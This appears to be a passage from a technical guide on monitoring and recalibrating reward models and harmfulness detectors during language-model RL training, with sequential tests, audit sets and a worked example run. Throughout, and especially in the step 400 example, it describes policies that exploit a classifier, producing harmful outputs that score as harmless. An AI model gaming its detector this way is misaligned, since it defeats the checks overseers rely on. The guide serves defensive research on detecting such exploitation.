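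Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed, so continuous updates alone did not prevent instability. In Asghari and colleagues' method, the signal for a response is the predicted probability that it beats the alternative, minus one half, so the two signals for any pair add up to zero. Adding a small positive constant to each signal prevented the collapse. The constant makes training slightly favour the responses the policy already gives.

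The labels came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human preferences. The same model judged the final policies, so the evaluation cannot reveal this simulated labeler's consistent mistakes. The results are strong evidence that collecting fresh comparisons is a good use of a labelling budget, but they do not show how the reward model's own error rates changed.

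*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents R2M, a method that updates the reward model at every step without new labels. R2M gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, its internal representations of the prompt and response. After each policy update, R2M pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and treats the higher-scoring one as preferred. It uses these pairs to update the scoring layer and the component that reads the hidden states, while the rest of the reward model stays frozen.

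The table shows win rates for policies trained with RLOO, a method that compares each response with the others in its group.

| Reward model | Chat, Qwen 2.5 3B | Chat, Llama 3 8B | Summarisation, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 26.0% | 30.2% | 75.3% |
| Scoring layer updated on its own labels | 27.0% | 31.8% | 66.9% |
| Trained further on real preferences, then frozen | 27.4% | 32.2% | 67.3% |
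| R2M | 31.2% | 38.2% | 81.6% |

R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from 72.3% to 77.4% with the Qwen policy and 78.6% with the Llama policy. The policies' hidden states therefore seem to contain useful information about quality. But the held-out comparisons did not come from the policies being trained, so they provide little evidence about errors that those policies might exploit. A policy's hidden states may also become less informative as training changes them, so occasional checks against human labels are important.

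### Labels that repeat the judge's mistakes

New labels help only if they are more accurate than the verdicts they replace. A team in case B might have the same judge label the current policy's outputs and train a new classifier on those labels. Training the policy has raised the share of wrong labels from 10% to 17%, so the new classifier would learn more of the judge's mistakes than the old one did.

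Experiments with self-generated labels mostly support this concern. "Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling" reimplements a method that samples ten responses, groups those with the same meaning and treats a response from the largest group as preferred. Retraining the reward model on these labels gave lower win rates than ordinary PPO in three of four comparisons. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B on summarisation, the win rate fell from 80.5% to 72.8%.

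Huang and colleagues found that updating the scoring layer on its own labels helped slightly on chat but reduced the summarisation win rate by more than 8 points. Further training on real preferences reduced it almost as much, so the fall may have a cause other than self-labelling. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also describes a system whose self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable judge, and concludes that human preferences from outside the system are still needed. The survey nevertheless favours updating the judge along with the policy. One approach it describes trains the reward model against the policy as an opponent, which reduces the need for fresh human labels at each step.

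Independent labels need not cover every output. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, let a language model label all the comparisons in a dataset, then send a small share to people:

1. Train a reward model on the language model's labels.
2. Rank the comparisons by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label.
3. Have people label comparisons near the bottom of the ranking, where mistakes are most common.
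4. Reverse the labels at the very bottom, where the reward model disagrees most strongly.
5. Retrain on the corrected labels and those near the top of the ranking, then repeat.

On two public datasets, this method produced labels about as accurate as full human annotation with 6–7% of the human effort, but the datasets were fixed and no policy had been trained to exploit the labeler. If a judge makes the same mistake every time, the reward model can learn the mistake and confidently agree with the judge's wrong labels. Those labels then rank at the top, where people check less than 0.1% of the data. Developers who use this method on a policy's outputs should therefore also have people check a random sample, including comparisons on which the judge and the reward model agree.

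The independent labeler should also have different weaknesses from the judge, as a person or a program that runs tests usually does.

### Comparing scores between rounds

After retraining, new scores also can't be compared directly with old ones. Both the zero point and the scale of a pairwise reward model can change from one fit to the next. If the average reward falls from 3.0 to 0.7 after a refit, the policy may still have improved.

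A fixed audit set restores a common reference for comparing scores from different versions of the classifier. Developers save a set of outputs with trusted labels, never train on them, and score them with every version. Suppose the audit scores have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0 under the old reward model, and a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.0 under the new one. If the old policy's average reward under the old model is 3.0, it is one standard deviation above the audit mean. If the new policy's average reward under the new model is 0.7, it is 1.2 standard deviations above the audit mean.

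Wolf and colleagues similarly rescale each reward model to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one before comparing them, because changing the zero point or scale does not affect which policy scores higher. Developers have to rescale both models on the same outputs. If they rescaled each model on its own policy's outputs, every average would be zero and would not show any progress.

Even on a common scale, a higher reward may reflect a change in which qualities the reward model scores highly. Huang and colleagues' updated reward model gave higher scores than the frozen one, and they suggest this was partly because their loss function widens the differences between responses. Developers can compare the two classifiers more fairly by using the trusted labels on the audit set to measure the sensitivity, specificity and AUROC of both on the same outputs.

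An audit set made only of old outputs would miss new ways of exploiting the classifier. Developers can add a random, independently labelled sample of each new policy's outputs while keeping the earlier samples separate. They can then test the retrained classifier on the earlier samples to see whether it has become less accurate on them, and on the new sample to see whether retraining fixed the errors that prompted it.

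A retrained classifier also needs new thresholds and calibration, because the old error rates were measured on a different model. The labels for this have to be separate from those used in retraining, or the classifier will look more accurate than it is. If a team can collect only 500 labels on current outputs and uses them all for retraining, it would have no way to tell whether the new classifier is better than the old one.

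## Scheduling checks and updates during a run

A training run may last hundreds of steps, and a reassuring check at step 100 may be out of date by step 200. A team therefore has to repeat its tests and audits, and should decide in advance how to respond to each possible result. Repeated tests produce more false alarms, and the policy may change in response to the classifier the team is checking.

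### Sequential tests

Suppose a team compares the flagged share with a well-measured reference at 20 checkpoints, using fresh outputs and a 5% significance level each time. Even if nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Testing after every output makes false alarms even more likely. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) examined a common industry practice of repeating a test on a rolling window as each new observation arrives. This practice raised false alarms on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed.

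Dividing the significance level by 20 solves this problem, but each test then needs nearly twice as many outputs for the same power, and the team has to know the number of tests beforehand. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) recommends confidence sequences instead. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals with a 95% probability that every one of them contains the true value, so a team can check as often as it likes.

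A closely related method works like a series of bets that the flagged share has risen:

1. Start with a capital of 1.
2. Before looking at the next output, choose a stake λ using only earlier outputs.
3. Multiply the capital by 1 + λ × (v − p₀), where v is 1 for a flagged output and 0 otherwise, and p₀ is the reference share.
4. Raise an alarm if the capital ever reaches 20.

If the flagged share is still p₀ or lower, the capital does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, it then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

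In the harmfulness example, p₀ is 6.7% after training. With a stake of 0.41, each flagged output multiplies the capital by 1.38 and each unflagged one by 0.97. If harm rises from 2% to 5%, the capital reaches 20 after about 650 outputs on average. If harm rises only to 3%, reaching 20 takes about 5,400 outputs, even with the best stake for that change.

Two adjustments make the method suitable for a policy's outputs. Outputs to the same prompt can be similar, so the team should place one bet per prompt and let v be the share of that prompt's outputs that the detector flags. The reference share is an estimate, so p₀ should be the upper end of its confidence interval.

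Sequential tests can also use labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many predicted ones, much like the difference estimator. Their limit on false alarms holds for any kind of shift, so the method suits regular audits. However, it tests the average error since monitoring began, so a late change takes time to show. If harm stays at 2% for nine checkpoints and rises to 5% at the tenth, the average is only 2.3%. Restarting the test after each audit makes it react faster, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. With the betting method, a team that plans four starts can keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5% by raising the alarm level from 20 to 80.

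*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces true labels with a model's estimates of the classifier's errors. It argues that false discoveries would increase substantially only if a shift targeted rare cases with a low error but a high estimated error. Training against a detector favours the opposite, cases with a high error but a low estimated error, so the method may never raise an alarm if the error estimator shares the detector's weakness.

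### Separating a changed judge from a changed policy

When the judge is a commercial model, its provider may update it without notice. Li addresses this with an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labelled outputs that the current judge rescores at regular intervals. One betting process tracks the quality of new outputs, and another tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels on the anchors. Only a change in the judge can change that gap. If both processes raise alarms at about the same time, the method attributes the alarms to the judge, because the first process also uses its scores.

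Li tested this with a real version change, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the method attributed the drift to the judge in all 60 runs. When a stricter prompt changed the judge's scores enough to affect the main process, the method identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs. The team needs to rescore the anchors often so that their alarm triggers early enough to prevent a wrong verdict. The whole system cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score every output.

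Anchors are useful when the judge is behind an API or when a policy judges itself. They cannot show that a policy has learned to exploit a frozen judge, because the judge still gives the anchors the same scores.

### Tracking the base rate at every step

Online label-shift methods update the estimated base rate continuously. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, start with a classifier trained on labelled data. In each round they do the following:

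1. Estimate the current class shares from a small unlabelled batch, using black box shift estimation.
2. Calculate a model's loss on each class in the old labelled data, and weight these losses by the estimated shares. Under label shift, this estimates the model's loss on current data.
3. Adjust the model by one gradient step to reduce the estimated loss.

The estimates are unbiased if the confusion matrix is known exactly, but a small batch makes them noisy. Averaging over several rounds reduces the noise but makes the estimates lag behind a changing base rate. The table shows this trade-off for the harmfulness detector when the team scores 1,000 outputs per round and about 2% of them are harmful. All figures are in percentage points, and the total error combines noise and lag.

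| Rounds averaged | Error from noise | Total error if harm rises 0.1 points per round | Total error if harm rises 1 point per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.97 | 9.5 |

The best window is about six rounds for the slow rise and two for the fast one. Bai and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations. When each round supplied one example, adding information from a window of recent rounds reduced their method's error under all four kinds of shift. With 100 examples per round, it increased the error under the two abrupt shifts.

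A team training a language model has an easier choice, because it can save a checkpoint and sample as many outputs as its budget allows. Sampling 20,000 outputs reduces the noise from a single round to 0.2 points, but the error of about 0.9 points from the original calibration labels remains.

Large gradient steps create a similar trade-off because they follow changes quickly but also follow noise. The best step size depends on how much the class shares will move, which is unknown in advance. Bai and colleagues therefore run several versions with different step sizes and give more weight to those with lower estimated losses. For 10,000 rounds, nine versions are enough. In a simulation with fast changes, their method had an error of 4.0%, compared with 5.5% for a single small step size and 7.8% for the unadjusted model. When the shares changed slowly, the small step size was slightly better.

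### What the regret guarantee promises

Dynamic regret is the total loss of the adapted models minus the total loss of the best possible model for each round. Bai and colleagues prove that their method's expected regret is at most

constant × V^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

where T is the number of rounds and V is the sum of all changes in the class shares. If harm falls steadily from 20% to 2%, V is 0.36, because the harmful and harmless shares each move by 0.18. Dividing the bound by T gives the average excess loss per round, which is proportional to (V/T)^(1/3). Spreading the same fall over ten times as many rounds therefore cuts the bound on the average by a little more than half.

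The guarantee still allows individual rounds to go badly, and its constant becomes large when the classifier barely separates the classes. In *Online Label Shift*, Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023) also obtain optimal dynamic regret without knowing the amount of drift, by predicting the class shares as they change. They extend the approach to streams with labels and often improve accuracy by 1–3%.

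These results assume label shift in every round. More rounds would not reduce the 23-point error that the old confusion matrix causes in case B, where training rewards the classifier's verdict.

Regret is also the wrong measure when the policy reacts to the classifier, because it compares classifiers only on the outputs that occurred, and a different classifier would have led the policy to produce different outputs. For example, if a policy collapses onto one kind of harmful output, a classifier that calls everything harmful makes no mistakes, so it has no regret in later rounds even though training has failed.

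Wolf and colleagues describe repeated RLHF as performative prediction, in which a model influences the data it later has to predict. In this framework, the best reward model has the lowest loss on the outputs it leads the policy to produce. A reward model with low regret on a fixed sequence of outputs may not meet this standard. The online guarantees are more relevant to a detector that only monitors, as long as its error rates stay fixed within each difficulty band.

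### How quickly a calibration goes stale

*C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) recalibrates its sampling thresholds every 50 steps. The method stops GRPO from sampling more answers to a problem once the existing answers agree strongly enough, using thresholds calibrated on 200 problems with known solutions. At each recalibration, the current policy answers these 200 problems again, and the method recalculates the thresholds from the new answers.

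They bound the expected change in a threshold between recalibrations by

C × √(η × Δ × g² ÷ 2β)

where Δ is the number of steps, η the learning rate, g the size of the gradient and β the strength of the KL penalty. C depends on the distribution of calibration scores near the threshold. Waiting four times as long therefore doubles the bound. The result assumes that the policy's log probabilities change smoothly, that rewards lie between −1 and 1, and that training includes a KL penalty.

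The square root is better treated as a rule of thumb. The proof limits how far the policy moves from its original reference, then applies that limit without justification to the movement between two later checkpoints. If a policy keeps moving in one direction, as it might when exploiting a classifier, the error can grow in proportion to the number of steps.

In an experiment on school mathematics, the final policy sampled an average of 10.4 answers per problem when the thresholds were updated every 50 steps, 13.5 when they were updated every 100 steps, and 18.2 when they were never updated. Updating every 25 steps doubled the calibration work without measurably improving accuracy. Outdated thresholds mainly wasted computation in this experiment, because an exact checker supplied the reward.

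A harmfulness detector can become unreliable after a much smaller change. If 2% of outputs are harmful and another 1% become harmful without being flagged, the detector's sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.60.

For classifiers that supply the reward, evidence about exploitation is a better guide to timing. In the study of planted biases described earlier, the fastest exploitation took 68 steps, so an audit every 200 steps could come too late. Gupta and Joshi also report experiments that periodically replaced a flawed checker with a trusted one. Using the trusted checker every 10 steps made permanent plateaus temporary, but preventing collapse required using it every 2 steps. Even then, the policy kept producing the feature that triggered the error.

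### Stopping while the generator adapts

*Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) allows for feedback directly. A generator proposes a solution, a verifier that takes little compute scores it, and the generator uses the feedback to try again. The aim is to stop with accepted proposals while keeping the expected share of wrong ones below a chosen limit. The generator may adapt to the verifier in any way during the loop.

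The method needs a log of complete past loops in which every proposal has a true label. In each round, it compares the new proposal's recent scores with those of incorrect proposals from the same round of past loops:

evidence = (N + 1) × new proposal's weight ÷ sum of all the weights

N is the number of incorrect past proposals, and a proposal's weight estimates how much more typical its scores are of correct proposals than of incorrect ones. If the new proposal is wrong, it is interchangeable with the incorrect proposals in the log, so the evidence averages at most 1. The generator's adaptation does not invalidate the comparison because past loops already include its attempts to exploit the verifier.

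The basic version needs a lot of data. With 50 rounds and a 10% limit, accepting a single proposal requires an evidence value of 500, but 100 past loops can give at most 101. Hegazy and colleagues therefore use a second set of labelled loops to find a less strict rule that still meets the limit. In a simulation where the verifier gradually began to favour the wrong target, an average of 8.2% of accepted proposals were wrong under a 10% limit. They also applied the method to protein design, with 300 labelled loops for each of two generators.

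The past and new loops must come from the same process. This is plausible when a frozen policy repeatedly revises its answers, for example to produce training data. After the policy is updated, old loops may no longer be comparable to new ones. Applying the guarantee to a whole training run would require many labelled runs with the same setup, and few teams would have the resources for that.

### A complete run

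In this example, which uses invented numbers, the harmfulness detector starts with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and 20% of outputs are harmful. The detector penalises flagged outputs during training and filters outputs for reuse as training data. Every 100 steps, the team samples one output for each of 20,000 fixed prompts and sorts the scores into three bands. It then labels 220 outputs from the high band, 100 from the middle and 180 from the low band, as in the earlier audit.

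The unlabelled test passes if the share of flagged items has not risen and the score bands still fit a mixture of the harmful and harmless scores from the last calibration.

| | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged share | 21.7% | 6.7% | 8.4% | 8.3% |
| Base rate estimated from verdicts | 19.6% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Unlabelled test | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
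| Harmful outputs in the audit, flagged and unflagged | 179 and 11 | 59 and 1 | 47 and 1 | 50 and 6 |
| Base rate from the audit | 19.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| Sensitivity from the audit | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| False-positive rate from the audit | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Decision | Continue | Correct the prior | Recalibrate | Pause and retrain |

At step 100, little has changed and the team continues.

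At step 200, harm has fallen sharply but the error rates have not changed, as expected under label shift. The team applies the prior correction from the earlier example by moving the filter's threshold on the original scores from 0.20 to 0.75. It also sets the new reference for the flagged share to 6.7%.

At step 300, the harm rate estimated from the verdicts has doubled. But the middle band has grown from 14.8% to 16.1% of outputs, whereas label shift would have shrunk it slightly. In the audit, the team finds that the harm rate is still about 2% and that the false-positive rate has risen. The team reads the newly flagged outputs and sees that the policy now discusses dangerous subjects more frankly without giving harmful advice. The detector still flags most harmful outputs, so the team refits the detector's calibration on the weighted audit labels and updates the false-positive rate.

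At step 400, the unlabelled test passes. No band has changed by more than 0.1 points, and the recalibrated detector gives a base rate of 2.0%. But the audit finds six harmful outputs among the unflagged ones, above the earlier alarm level of four, so the team pauses.

Six outputs are too few for a precise estimate, so the team labels another 600 unflagged outputs during the pause. It finds 12 harmful ones instead of the expected one or two. Estimated sensitivity is about 0.51, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.37 to 0.67. The policy has learned to produce harmful outputs that score like harmless ones. A team that audited only after an alarm would have missed the problem.

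The team plans to return to the step 300 checkpoint and retrain the detector. It first labels more unflagged outputs from that checkpoint, because the earlier audit could have missed the start of the exploitation.

### What to record in a training report

Gupta and Joshi propose that researchers report a verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates, or Youden's J with a confidence interval, on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. They also recommend reporting a trusted measure of the reward alongside the training reward, results for both the final and the best checkpoint, and how much results vary between random seeds.

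The two error rates together are more informative than J alone. In the example, J was 0.85 both at the start and at step 300, although the false-positive rate had risen by a third. Measurements at the start and end can also miss changes in between, so a report should include every audit that led the team to change a threshold, the calibration or the classifier.

| What to record | Entry for the example run |
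|---|---|
| Classifier and its role | Version, threshold, and use as both a penalty and a data filter |
| Error rates on the policy's own outputs | Sensitivity 0.90 at the start and about 0.51 at step 400; false-positive rate 5.0% and 6.7% |
| Base rate and flagged share | 20% harmful and 22% flagged at the start; about 4% and 8.3% at step 400 |
| Sampling and labels | 20,000 prompts and 500 labels per checkpoint, the number of labels in each band, and 600 extra labels at step 400 |
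| Changes during the run | Prior corrected at step 200, recalibration at step 300, pause at step 400 |
| Decision rules | Alarm levels and audit limits, with the date when the team set them |
| Source of the labels | Who labelled the outputs, how often they disagreed, and whether they saw the scores |

Gupta and Joshi also recommend releasing the verdicts and code. If the team also releases the audit labels and their weights, other researchers can recalculate the error rates and check whether the decisions followed from those rates.
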